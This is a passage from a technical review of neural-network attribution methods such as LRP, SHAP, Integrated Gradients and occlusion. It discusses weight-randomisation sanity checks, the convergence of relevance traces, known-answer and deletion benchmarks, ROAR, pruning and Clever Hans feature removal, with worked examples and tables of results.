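The theorem counts against the argument that conservation makes a trace faithful. Conservation requires the score to account for the size of the output, and a score that does this can't also indicate which way the output would move. The theorem also applies to SHAP, so it doesn't favor perturbation methods.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and the score may be more reliable on trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. They prove that for the simple family of models a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under a suitable baseline.

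They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed features by up to 10% of their range to measure the actual effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method they tried performed close to random guessing.

Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. They test whether changing a pixel by 5% changes the output by more than 1%. For ten pixels and a model whose output never changes faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is a lot of computation for one explanation, but the error rates are guaranteed.

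### How far a local explanation reaches

Bilodeau and colleagues also present a positive result, that the gradient perfectly separates models that respond to a feature from those that don't if the changes are small enough. In their proof, however, how small the changes must be depends on the model. For any fixed size of change, a rich class of models contains one that is flat at the input and rises steeply just beyond it, so its gradient at the input matches that of a model that never responds.

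*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) uses this difficulty to define when an explanation is informative. The definition compares two sets of functions. The first contains every function the model could be, given its output for one input. The second contains only the functions in the first set that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels, so ruling out a few functions isn't enough.

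By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if it is guaranteed to have low gradients and curvature. SHAP's scores are uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Günther and colleagues add that many of their negative results also apply to any explanation derivable from the gradient. The 0-rule's input scores in a ReLU network can be derived from the gradient if the input is known.

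The definition suits an applicant or an auditor who receives the scores but not the model. An engineer with the model's files already knows the function, so no explanation can narrow it down, and a trace can only save the engineer work. Defenders of backward tracing usually have the engineer in mind, but they also offer traces to regulators, who often receive the scores without the model.

Günther and colleagues propose adding information to the explanation, such as a guarantee that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. Someone who has the network can do this for the 0-rule. At (1, 1), the gradient of zero holds wherever x1 + x2 is above 1, so the trace could include a guarantee that lowering x1 alone has no effect until it passes 0. In a deep network the guaranteed range may be tiny, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. If it is, removing an object from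 a photograph will usually take the input far outside that range.

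## Experiments with randomised weights and known ground truth

Most of the proofs concern worst cases or conditions that few real networks meet. Experiments can show how traces behave on trained networks, but nobody knows the correct trace for a large network. Researchers therefore either randomise the network's learned weights and check whether the trace changes, or build a task whose answer they already know.

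### Scrambling the weights

If a trace stays the same when random weights replace the ones a network learned, it can't explain a decision that the learned weights produced. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by randomising the image classifier Inception v3 in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, and comparing the heatmap after each step with the original. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and clothes.

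Another version of the test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about the real relation between images and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The heatmaps from the plain gradient changed in both tests, as did those from Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which passes the gradient backward but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network.

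The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. A bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomisation. But when they ranked the pixels by their signed scores, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the weights are.

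In a ReLU network, LRP's 0-rule gives the same input scores as gradient times input, which Adebayo and colleagues tested. They didn't test LRP itself, but their results imply that a 0-rule heatmap without signs can look convincing even when the network's weights are random.

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed that a bug in the code behind the original results had kept Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps identical when early layers were randomised. With the bug fixed, the heatmaps still stayed the same when only the last layer was randomised, so the main conclusion about this method holds.

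### How a trace can lose track of the output

Sixt and colleagues also found that several LRP rules fail the test, and they explained why. The z-plus rule divides each unit's relevance into shares that are never negative. The shares for a whole layer form a matrix Z, with a column for each upper unit and a row for each lower unit. Tracing through n layers multiplies n of these matrices:

R(input) = Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_n · R(output)

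Suppose the output layer has two units, "cat" and "dog", and every layer below has two units as well. "Cat" sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second. "Dog" sends 40% and 60%. If every layer divides relevance in these proportions, the two traces develop as follows:

| Layers passed | Trace for "cat" | Trace for "dog" | Gap in the first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
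| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 10 | (0.571, 0.429) | (0.571, 0.429) | 0.000006 |

Each layer multiplies the gap by 0.3, so if we think of the trace as a random walk, the starting point has almost no effect on where the walk ends after ten steps.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a sequence of non-negative matrices has a limit, the product of all of them converges to a matrix of rank 1, apart from two exceptions. In a rank-1 matrix C, every column is a multiple of the same column c, so for any starting relevance v

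C · v = λ · c

where λ is a single number. The upper layers can then change only λ, which is the strength of the heatmap and possibly its sign. Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so the strength disappears too.

The proof starts with the columns of the first matrix, which are vectors with no negative coordinates. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix combines these columns in non-negative amounts, so each new column lies between the old ones. The widest angle between columns therefore never grows. Sixt and colleagues show that it shrinks to zero unless the limit matrix has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles.

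Two columns are at right angles when their upper units share no lower unit. If "cat" sent all its relevance to the first unit and "dog" sent all its relevance to the second, the gap would stay at 1. Convolutional layers partly resemble this, because units at distant positions in an image draw on different patches. Convergence across the whole image is therefore slower than in dense layers, where every unit can draw on every unit below.

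The theorem applies to the z-plus rule and Deep Taylor Decomposition. It doesn't apply to the 0-rule, because negative shares can increase the difference between two traces. If "cat" sends shares of 1.5 and −0.5 while "dog" sends −0.5 and 1.5, the gap in the first score grows from 1 to 2 in a single layer. It also doesn't apply to DeepLIFT, which tracks positive and negative relevance separately but converts each into the other at negative weights.

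### Measurements on trained networks

The convergence theorem is about infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in three finite networks. Two were VGG-16 and ResNet-50, standard classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, and the third was a six-layer network trained on small images. They kept the trained weights, replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, and traced both down. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two traces point in the same direction, so the lower layers have erased the difference between the vectors. They repeated this with five random vectors for each of 200 images.

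| Method | Does the theorem apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| z-plus rule | yes | converged, among the fastest |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | no | converged |
| αβ-rule, α = 5, β = 4 | no | converged less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| 0-rule | no | did not converge |
| DeepLIFT | no | did not converge |
| DeepLIFT without mixing of signs | yes | converged, among the fastest |

The methods other than the 0-rule and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, though the αβ-rule with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The median for the z-plus rule was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

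The last row of the table is the best evidence that Sixt and colleagues have found the cause of convergence. When they changed DeepLIFT so that positive and negative relevance could no longer turn into each other, it converged, as the theory predicts. Having some negative shares isn't enough to prevent convergence, since the αβ-rule with α = 2 has them and still converges.

The researchers also compared the heatmap for the correct label with the heatmap for a randomly chosen label. They measured how alike the two were with structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the z-plus rule gave almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

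This is a serious problem for the claim that such a trace is causal. Covering the dog's face could lower the score for "spaniel" and raise the score for "cat". A heatmap that is the same for both labels can't predict both effects. The trace still uses the network's own weights, so it meets reading (a), but it barely depends on the layers that determine which label scores higher.

Many analysts avoid applying the z-plus rule in every layer. A common mixture uses the 0-rule in the dense layers near the output and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, the heatmaps from this mixture changed mainly in how strongly each region stood out. The details within each region stayed much the same.

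The mixture didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. Near its output, this network averages each feature over all positions, so the backward pass sends the same vector to every position. The convolutional layers just below work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, where a few overlapping filters can mix the whole image.

Other researchers had noticed that z-plus heatmaps hardly depend on the label, and proposed subtracting the heatmap for the other labels. Sixt and colleagues reply that this leaves the convergence unchanged. They suggest propagating negative relevance, as DeepLIFT does. They think the failure went unnoticed partly because most pictures in the standard datasets show only one kind of object, so a heatmap that marks the object looks right for any label.

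The measurements make LRP hard to defend with either the 0-rule or the z-plus rule. The 0-rule keeps information about the output, but in a ReLU network it is just gradient times input. The z-plus rule gives cleaner heatmaps but loses most of what the last layers contribute. The γ-rule lies between the two, and the theorem doesn't cover it as long as some shares are negative. Its behaviour presumably depends on γ, since it approaches the z-plus rule as γ grows.

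### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that researchers shouldn't use the test to rank methods. Most of the team helped to develop LRP, so they have a stake in the result, but their objections are sound.

They object to SSIM because it rewards noise. For two heatmaps A and B with means μ and variances σ², it is

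SSIM = (2μ_A·μ_B + C_1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C_1) · (2σ_AB + C_2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C_2)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the heatmaps, and C_1 and C_2 are small constants. If the heatmaps are unrelated, σ_AB is 0. With variances of 1 and a C_2 of 0.01, the second factor is then only 0.005. A method that ignored the network and drew new random numbers each time would therefore look extremely sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks also resemble noise, which helps them in this comparison.

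Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers of a network leaves a lot of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, nothing above them can respond to it, whatever their weights. A faithful heatmap should leave that patch blank before and after randomisation. When they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16 with five different random seeds, LRP still marked many of the same structures, such as faces and the outline of a fish.

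Strongly active units also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups of equal size feed into a unit above, and every unit in one group is ten times as active as every unit in the other. If the weights are random and the more active group's total contribution is positive, the less active group has about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much.

In networks such as ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised the weights of one convolution near the output and found that the scores for the 1,000 labels were still clearly correlated with the original ones. A similar relevance trace was therefore the correct result, because the network was still computing much the same thing.

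They conclude that the test can show whether randomising the weights changes a method's explanations at all, but not which of two methods that pass is better. They don't dispute that changing what a network does should change the explanation.

These objections barely weaken the results on convergence. In their main measurement, Sixt and colleagues kept all the trained weights and used cosine similarity instead of SSIM, so neither leftover structure nor a bias toward noisy heatmaps can explain the result. The comparison between labels did use SSIM, but SSIM's flaw is that it exaggerates differences between noisy heatmaps, which wouldn't make the heatmaps for "cat" and "spaniel" look the same.

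Results on the randomisation test also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld built images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their heatmaps looked different for a random network. Guided Backpropagation can therefore reflect something a network has learned. But two separately trained networks can differ in their early layers as well as their later ones, so the result doesn't show that the method responds to the last layer.

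### Different paths, same heatmap

*Playing the Network Backward* offers another reply to the randomisation test. A heatmap sums the relevance from all paths to each input, so different sets of paths can produce the same heatmap. In the example network at (1, 1), the random walk for the z-plus rule never visits h2. If we change the output from h1 − h2 to h1 + h2, the walk goes through h2 one third of the time, but it still reaches each input with probability ½.

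| | h1 − h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|
| share of relevance for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| walks through h2 | 0 | ⅓ |
| effect on y of setting x1 to 0 | 0 | 2 |

*Playing the Network Backward* compares the paths with the Hellinger distance. If P and Q are the probabilities of each path in the two networks,

H = √(1 − the sum over all paths of √(P · Q))

The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the networks have no path in common. For the two small networks it is about 0.43.

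The researchers randomised a vision transformer, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 layer by layer. The distance between an image's original paths and its paths after randomisation rose sharply at the first randomised layer, then levelled off near the value for fully random networks. Heatmaps kept much more of their structure than the paths did. After full randomisation of the vision transformer, the αβ-rule's pixel ranking still had a correlation of 0.454 with the original, the highest of all the methods tested. The amount an image's paths changed barely predicted how much its heatmap changed.

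This shows that the backward calculation contains information that the heatmap loses. An engineer who examines the paths could use this information, but a doctor or loan applicant who receives only a heatmap cannot. The paper concedes that "the map-level failure stands".

This test is also easy to pass, because the path probabilities depend directly on the weights and replacing the weights will usually change the probabilities. A large distance shows that two networks route relevance differently, but not that either set of paths predicts the effect of an intervention. In the table above, the paths show that the networks differ, but the effects of 0 and 2 come from running the networks.

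### Inputs that cancel noise

Known-answer tests avoid random networks, but they have to specify whether the answer concerns the network or the data. Imagine two microphones. The first records speech and traffic, and the second records only traffic. A network estimates the loudness of the speech by subtracting the second from the first:

x1 = speech + traffic
x2 = traffic
y = x1 − x2

If the speech is 1 and the traffic is 2, then x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and y = 1. The 0-rule gives x1 a score of 3 and x2 a score of −2. Occlusion gives the same scores, because setting x2 to 0 raises y from 1 to 3. Both methods correctly show that the network depends heavily on the second microphone.

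But if the traffic stopped, both microphone readings would drop by 2 and y would still be 1. The second microphone by itself also carries no information about the speech. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Stefan Haufe and colleagues have built test data around suppressors. They treat importance assigned to a suppressor as a mistake, because suppressors have no statistical association with the target.

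PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues proposed in 2018, can give the answer that Haufe's group wants. It estimates which direction in the data carries the signal:

a = cov(x) · w / (wᵀ · cov(x) · w)

Here w contains the weights, and cov(x) contains the variances and covariances of the inputs. If speech and traffic are independent and each have variance 1, then cov(x) has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). With w = (1, −1), this gives a = (1, 0). The method multiplies each weight by its entry in a, so x1 receives all the relevance and x2 receives none.

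Neither answer is wrong. An engineer who needs to know what happens if the second microphone fails should use the score of −2, which fits reading (b), while a scientist who wants to know which recording contains the speech should use the score of 0. The score of 0 depends on how the inputs vary together in the data, so it can't be computed from the network's weights alone. It also isn't a causal effect in the sense of reading (d), because covariances alone aren't enough to establish what causes what.

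PatternAttribution also loses its advantage in deep networks. Sixt and colleagues found that it converges too, though more slowly than the z-plus rule, so its heatmaps depend less and less on the label.

### Planted features and object outlines

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained a network on a numerical task with six inputs, of which only two determined the answer. At test time they introduced a misleading pattern by making one of the irrelevant inputs closely follow the answer. Since the network had not trained on this pattern, they expected a good explanation not to reflect it.

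They measured how well each method's scores matched the two relevant inputs, with 100% as a perfect match. For a small neural network, the results were:

| Method | Ordinary test data | With the planted feature |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 88.4% | 83.3% |
| LIME | 89.1% | 85.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 90.3% | 84.9% |
| occlusion | 91.3% | 86.5% |

Integrated Gradients, the only one of the four methods that works backward through the network, did about as well as the others. The comparison didn't include LRP.

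They also tested TinyBERT, a small transformer that had to recognise sentences containing "apple" or "banana". In 95% of such sentences, they inserted an irrelevant word such as "peach". For this task they measured how much the output changed when they altered each word, weighted by the word's score. This weighted change fell from 12.4% to 5.9% for Integrated Gradients, from 14.2% to 11.0% for SHAP, and from 18.0% to 17.5% for LIME.

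Tan and colleagues wrongly assume that a feature added after training can't affect the predictions, and this flaw affects all of this experiment's results. Training doesn't force a network to ignore a new feature. In another task, they put a bright pixel in the corner of images of squares, and a network can respond to a bright pixel it has never seen. A nonzero occlusion score would be evidence that it did respond, and crediting the pixel would then be correct.

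Other tests use an object's location as the ground truth. CLEVR-XAI, by Arras, Osman and Samek (2022), uses questions about computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known. Binder and colleagues class it with tests that check whether relevance falls on a known area. Such tests can detect a trace that marks the wrong object. But an object's outline shows where the evidence for a correct answer lies, and the network may have used something else.

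*Playing the Network Backward* applies this kind of test to a vision transformer, with 565 test images and outlines accurate to the pixel. It includes several backward rules:

| Method | Relevance inside the object |
|---|---|
| αβ-rule, tuned to favour strong paths | 0.711 |
| γ-rule | 0.644 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 |
| αβ-rule, untuned | 0.509 |
| plain gradient | 0.411 |

Three of the backward rules beat KernelSHAP. But KernelSHAP did best on a test that measured only whether the highest-scoring point lay inside the object, with 96.1% against 85.5% for AttnLRP. Part of this lead came from how the test counted hits. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a patch the same score, and the top patch counted as a hit if just one of its pixels lay inside the object's outline.

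The settings of the αβ-rule mattered more than the differences between most methods. In one series of runs, the share of relevance inside the object rose from 0.461 to 0.723 when the researchers changed only the temperature, which controls how heavily the trace weights the largest contributions. The network and images stayed the same, so the information the network used can't have changed. If the network relied partly on the background, the setting that put the most relevance inside the object could be the least faithful.

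### A system with known equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses equations in place of outlines. The Lorenz-63 system has three variables:

dx/dt = 10 · (y − x)
dy/dt = x · (28 − z) − y
dz/dt = x · y − (8/3) · z

The researchers simulated the system in small time steps and trained a network with three hidden layers to forecast all three variables 25 steps ahead. The forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance in the test data. Because the equations are known, one can calculate the true sensitivity of each forecast to each starting value without the network.

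The study compared seven methods with three such references. The first was the true sensitivity, which corresponds to the plain gradient. The second was the sensitivity multiplied by the current state, as in gradient times input. The third was the sensitivity summed along a line from a baseline, as in Integrated Gradients.

Each method agreed best with the reference built in the same way. For all methods except the z-plus rule, the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the matching reference, and 0.19 to 0.33 with those of the others. The same method can therefore look excellent or poor depending on which reference it is compared with. This is strong evidence that researchers need to name the estimand, the quantity an explanation is meant to estimate, before they call the explanation accurate.

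The LRP rules also differed from one another. The signed scores of the ε-rule and the γ-rule had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input. Those of the z-plus rule had a correlation of only 0.68, even though the researchers used that rule in just one layer and the ε-rule in all the others.

These references describe the weather-like system rather than the network being explained. The plain gradient is exactly the network's sensitivity, so when it differs from the system's true sensitivity, the network has learned the wrong sensitivity. When an LRP explanation differs from the reference, the cause could be the network, the LRP rule or both.

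The study found that the network's sensitivities were often least accurate where its forecasts were best. In the stable parts of the system, small errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong dependencies. Near the unstable centre, its forecasts were worse, but most methods agreed better with the equations. A trace that accurately reported the network's mistaken dependencies in the stable regions would therefore score lower on this test.

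## Experiments that remove what the trace marks as important

Few networks have a known correct explanation to check a trace against, but anyone who can run a network can delete part of its input and see how the output changes. If a trace marks the pixels that a decision depends on, deleting them should change the output more than deleting other pixels does.

### Flipping pixels and deleting tokens

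Pixel flipping turns this idea into a test. A researcher ranks the pixels by their scores, replaces them one at a time with a neutral value, and records the output after each replacement. For text, the researcher deletes tokens or replaces them with a placeholder. If f_k is the output after k of the d inputs are gone, the area under the resulting curve is

area = (1/d) · the sum of (f_(k−1) + f_k)/2, for k from 1 to d

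Removing the most relevant inputs first (MoRF) should make the output fall early, leaving a small area under the curve, while removing the least relevant first (LeRF) should make it fall later, leaving a large area. Delta AUC is the LeRF area minus the MoRF area, and it should be close to zero for a random order.

We can see what this measures by adding a third input to the example network, so that y = h1 − h2 + 0.4·x3. When all three inputs are 1, y is 1.4. Occlusion and the 0-rule both give x3 a score of 0.4 and the other inputs 0. The Shapley values with a baseline of zero are 0.5 each for x1 and x2 and 0.4 for x3. The z-plus rule also ranks x3 last.

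| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|
| x3, x1, x2 (occlusion, 0-rule) | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 |
| x1, x2, x3 (Shapley values, z-plus rule) | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.83 |
| average of all six orders | 1.4, 1.27, 0.8, 0 | 0.92 |

Occlusion ranks below Shapley values here, although each of its scores is the exact effect of deleting one input. Deleting x1 matters only after x2 has been deleted, and the curve reflects this effect while occlusion scores don't. The ranking also doesn't separate backward rules from perturbation methods, since one of each is tied at every rank.

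Pixel flipping uses only the order of the scores. The z-plus rule gives the inputs scores of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.23, which differ from the Shapley values, but the two methods tie on pixel flipping. A good pixel-flipping result therefore can't establish that a score equals the effect of an intervention, which reading (b) requires.

Faithfulness correlation also uses the sizes of the scores. Researchers remove sets of pixels, add up the scores in each set, and correlate these sums with the changes in the output. The result depends on how many inputs are removed at once. In the example, when we remove one input at a time, occlusion and the 0-rule have a correlation of 1 with the drops in output, while Shapley values and the z-plus rule have a correlation of −1. When we remove two at a time, the signs swap.

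### DLBacktrace's own benchmark

Sankarapu and colleagues tested DLBacktrace on 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-34 classifier with a test accuracy of about 76%. DLBacktrace had a faithfulness correlation of 0.199, compared with 0.009 to 0.018 for Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. On pixel flipping, where lower is better, DLBacktrace scored 0.199 and the other four methods scored between 0.249 and 0.253.

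Sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap in correlation. If the score is an average over images, each average has a standard error of at most 1/√500, or 0.045. But a correlation of 0.199 means that the scores account for about 4% of the variation in the output changes, which is weak evidence for choosing which parts of a network to shut down. Sankarapu and colleagues don't say how many pixels they changed at a time or what they replaced them with, and the image test has no random ordering for comparison. These details and a random ordering would help show whether the rival methods, which all score almost zero, failed or were poorly suited to the set-up.

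They also measured how much each explanation changed when they altered the image slightly. DLBacktrace scored 0.617 and the other methods scored between 154 and 1,070, after the researchers left out some infinite values. If they didn't rescale the explanations first, these scores partly reflect each method's units, because multiplying every value in two explanations by ten also multiplies the distance between them by ten.

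The test on text turned out differently. With BERT, an early transformer, classifying the sentiment of film reviews from the SST-2 collection, DLBacktrace came fourth of seven:

| Method | MoRF area | LeRF area | Delta AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −6.7 | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 14.6 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| attention rollout | 16.1 | 37.9 | 21.8 |
| DLBacktrace | 15.4 | 30.7 | 15.3 |
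| Grad-CAM | 20.0 | 21.7 | 1.8 |
| random order | 25.1 | 25.7 | 0.6 |
| Input Grad | 27.8 | 19.3 | −8.4 |

DLBacktrace clearly beats a random order, so its scores contain real information about which words the classifier responds to. But the winner by a wide margin is Integrated Gradients, which Sankarapu and colleagues criticise for giving approximate values and needing a baseline. (They say the areas measure the model's confidence. A curve of probabilities can't have a negative area, so they must have used some other output, perhaps the raw score.)

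SHAP and LIME appear only in a third test, which used 1,024 loan records and has no deletion curve. Its main measure is MPRT, on which DLBacktrace scored 0.56, SHAP 0.68 and LIME 0.93 (lower is better). Sankarapu and colleagues describe MPRT as how much an input can change before its explanation does. Elsewhere the abbreviation stands for the model parameter randomisation test, the scrambling test of Adebayo and colleagues. Sankarapu and colleagues probably ran that test, since their results include a value for each of four layers.

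A vendor's test on one network per type of data can show that a product works better than chance and is worth trying, but not that backward tracing beats perturbation. This one doesn't compare the two in a deletion test. The paper's conclusion that DLBacktrace performs better "across various model types" also doesn't fit its own result on text.

### Comparisons on language models

Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than the alternatives on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, and that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass. One alternative is Ali and colleagues' simpler method, which holds the attention weights constant and which later papers call CP-LRP. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that the gap between the two methods was small. AttnLRP's softmax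 rule, which lets queries and keys receive relevance, apparently has little effect on which tokens rank highest.

For a comparison between families, the most useful numbers come from *Noiser* (2025), which proposes a perturbation method of the same name and tests it against nine others. The models are open ones from 2024, with half a billion to nine billion parameters. Higher scores mean greater faithfulness, and these are the averages for a task called LongRA:

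| Method | Six models | Without the two Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| Noiser | 5.07 | 4.99 |
| occlusion | 3.01 | 2.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.58 | 2.49 |
| gradient times input | 2.40 | 2.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.25 | 2.73 |
| SHAP | 1.95 | 1.87 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The last column excludes the two Gemma models because their published results are identical to four decimal places for eight of the ten methods. Two models of different sizes are very unlikely to match this closely, so somebody probably copied a column by mistake. Without the Gemma models, occlusion and Integrated Gradients score almost the same.

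Noiser's lead deserves some caution because its developers ran the test. Among the other methods, neither family is consistently better, since occlusion does slightly better than the backward methods and LIME does much worse. On a second task, WikiBio, occlusion again scored more than twice as high as LIME (3.67 against 1.54), so methods that alter the input differ more from one another than from the backward methods.

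*Noiser* also uses a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether a prompt can still be answered from the top-ranked half of its words. This tests whether those words are enough for Llama-3.3-70B, but the model that produced the original output may have relied on different ones.

This comparison omits LRP, and so do others that might have settled the question. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes another backward method and tests it by masking the top-ranked tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but compares it only with methods based on gradients, attention or decomposition. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods from different families, including gradient times input, occlusion and LIME, but leaves out LRP.

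### Judging a trace by perturbation

These tests are somewhat circular. Defenders of backward tracing say that perturbation only approximates a decision, then cite perturbation experiments to show that their traces are more faithful. Doing well on a deletion test is evidence of faithfulness only if deleting inputs reveals what a decision depends on, and in that case a person with enough computing time could delete inputs and skip the trace.

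The best reply is that any causal claim has to predict the result of some intervention, and deletion is the easiest to carry out. A trace is computed without deleting anything, so if it correctly ranks the inputs by the effect of deleting them, that ranking is a real prediction, much as Madsen and colleagues ask in their agreement condition. Anyone who wants "causal" to mean more than "computed from the network" has to accept some test by intervention.

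This reply justifies the test, but it gives up the contrast between tracing and perturbation, because the trace becomes a prediction of what perturbation would measure. That prediction can still be very useful because it takes much less compute. Some of the prompts that Tan, Zhang and colleagues study average 12,374 tokens, so occlusion would need more than 12,000 runs of the model to score every token once, while a trace needs a single backward pass.

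The forecast also applies only to the deletions tested. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences from a prompt and records how the probability of the model's original answer falls. Its method beat the alternatives in all 40 comparisons, and the paper concludes that the method better captures the model's "causal reasoning". The comparisons reuse the same two models and two datasets, so they are far from independent. A low area under the probability curve shows that the method finds sentences whose removal makes the original answer less probable. It doesn't show how the model uses those sentences, since two models could depend on the same ones and combine them differently.

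### Inputs the network has never seen

A photograph with a third of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may be reacting to the grey. This is a failure of validity in Madsen and colleagues' sense, and it can affect the ranking of methods. If a method scatters its top pixels across the image, greying them out creates speckle everywhere, while a method that concentrates them leaves most of the picture clean. The first method could score better just because speckle confuses the classifier.

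Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher uses an attribution method to pick, say, the top 30% of pixels in every training and test image, replaces them with a neutral value, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network has seen grey patches in training, a drop in its accuracy should come from the missing information, and a larger drop indicates a better attribution method.

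But the new network isn't the one that the trace explained. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the data and the original network computes y = x1, ignoring x2. A correct trace gives x1 all the credit. When ROAR deletes x1 everywhere, the new network learns to use x2 and its accuracy doesn't drop, so the correct trace fails the test. A method that wrongly credited both inputs equally would do better, because deleting both would leave the new network no input to predict y from.

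Retraining can also let the new network learn the answer from the shape of the deleted region. If the trace marks a cat's outline, deleting it leaves a cat-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognise, and accuracy then stays high because the trace marked the cat accurately.

So ROAR measures where the data contain information about the label, averaged over a whole dataset. It is a reasonable way to choose which pixels to keep when compressing a dataset. Deletion without retraining more directly tests why a particular network made a particular decision, even though it produces unnatural inputs. Training the original network with missing inputs would avoid both the unnatural inputs and the need to retrain, but this doesn't help with a network that has already been trained.

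### Pruning by relevance

Pruning removes parts of the network and leaves the inputs unchanged. An engineer traces many decisions, averages the relevance of each unit, weight or attention head, and deletes the parts with the lowest scores. Hatefi and colleagues (2025) prune language models this way. Sankarapu and colleagues suggest shutting down whole nodes or pathways based on their contribution, and they list pruning among their plans for future work.

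If the pruned network still works, the trace correctly identified the deleted parts as dispensable. But a trace can also mark a necessary part as dispensable. In the example network, the z-plus rule gives h2 a relevance of 0 for all four combinations of inputs, so pruning removes h2 first. Without h2, the network computes x1 + x2, which is still right in three cases but gives 2 instead of 1 when both inputs are on. The 0-rule gives h2 a relevance of −1 in that last case, which correctly implies that deleting h2 raises the output by 1.

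An engineer who looks only at average accuracy might never notice this, particularly if both inputs are rarely on together. Large networks also have a lot of redundancy, so deleting parts at random can do little harm. A pruning result is therefore informative only when compared with random deletion and simpler rules, such as deleting the smallest weights. Even if pruning by the trace clearly beats these alternatives, that shows only that the low scores were right. Testing the high scores requires deleting the parts that the trace ranks highest, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* does in a second set of experiments on the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

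### Finding and removing a Clever Hans feature

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Researchers use the name for networks that get the right answer from the wrong feature, such as a copyright tag that appears on many photographs of horses. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) presents a procedure that uses LRP to find such features and then removes them from the network.

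The first step, called SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), computes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps together. If most heatmaps for "horse" mark the animal but one cluster marks the bottom corner, a person can look at that cluster and see the tag. The next step finds the direction in some layer's activations that represents the tag. A simple way is to take the average activation of images with the tag and subtract the average of images without it. Call this direction v, scaled to length 1, and call the average activation of clean images z. A new layer then replaces each activation a with

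a − v · (vᵀa) + v · (vᵀz)

which sets the part of a that lies along v to its value in a typical clean image. With v = (1, 0), a = (5, 2) and z = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2).

This is an intervention on a hidden variable. The heatmaps only suggest where to intervene, and a change in the network's behaviour after the intervention shows that it relied on the tag.

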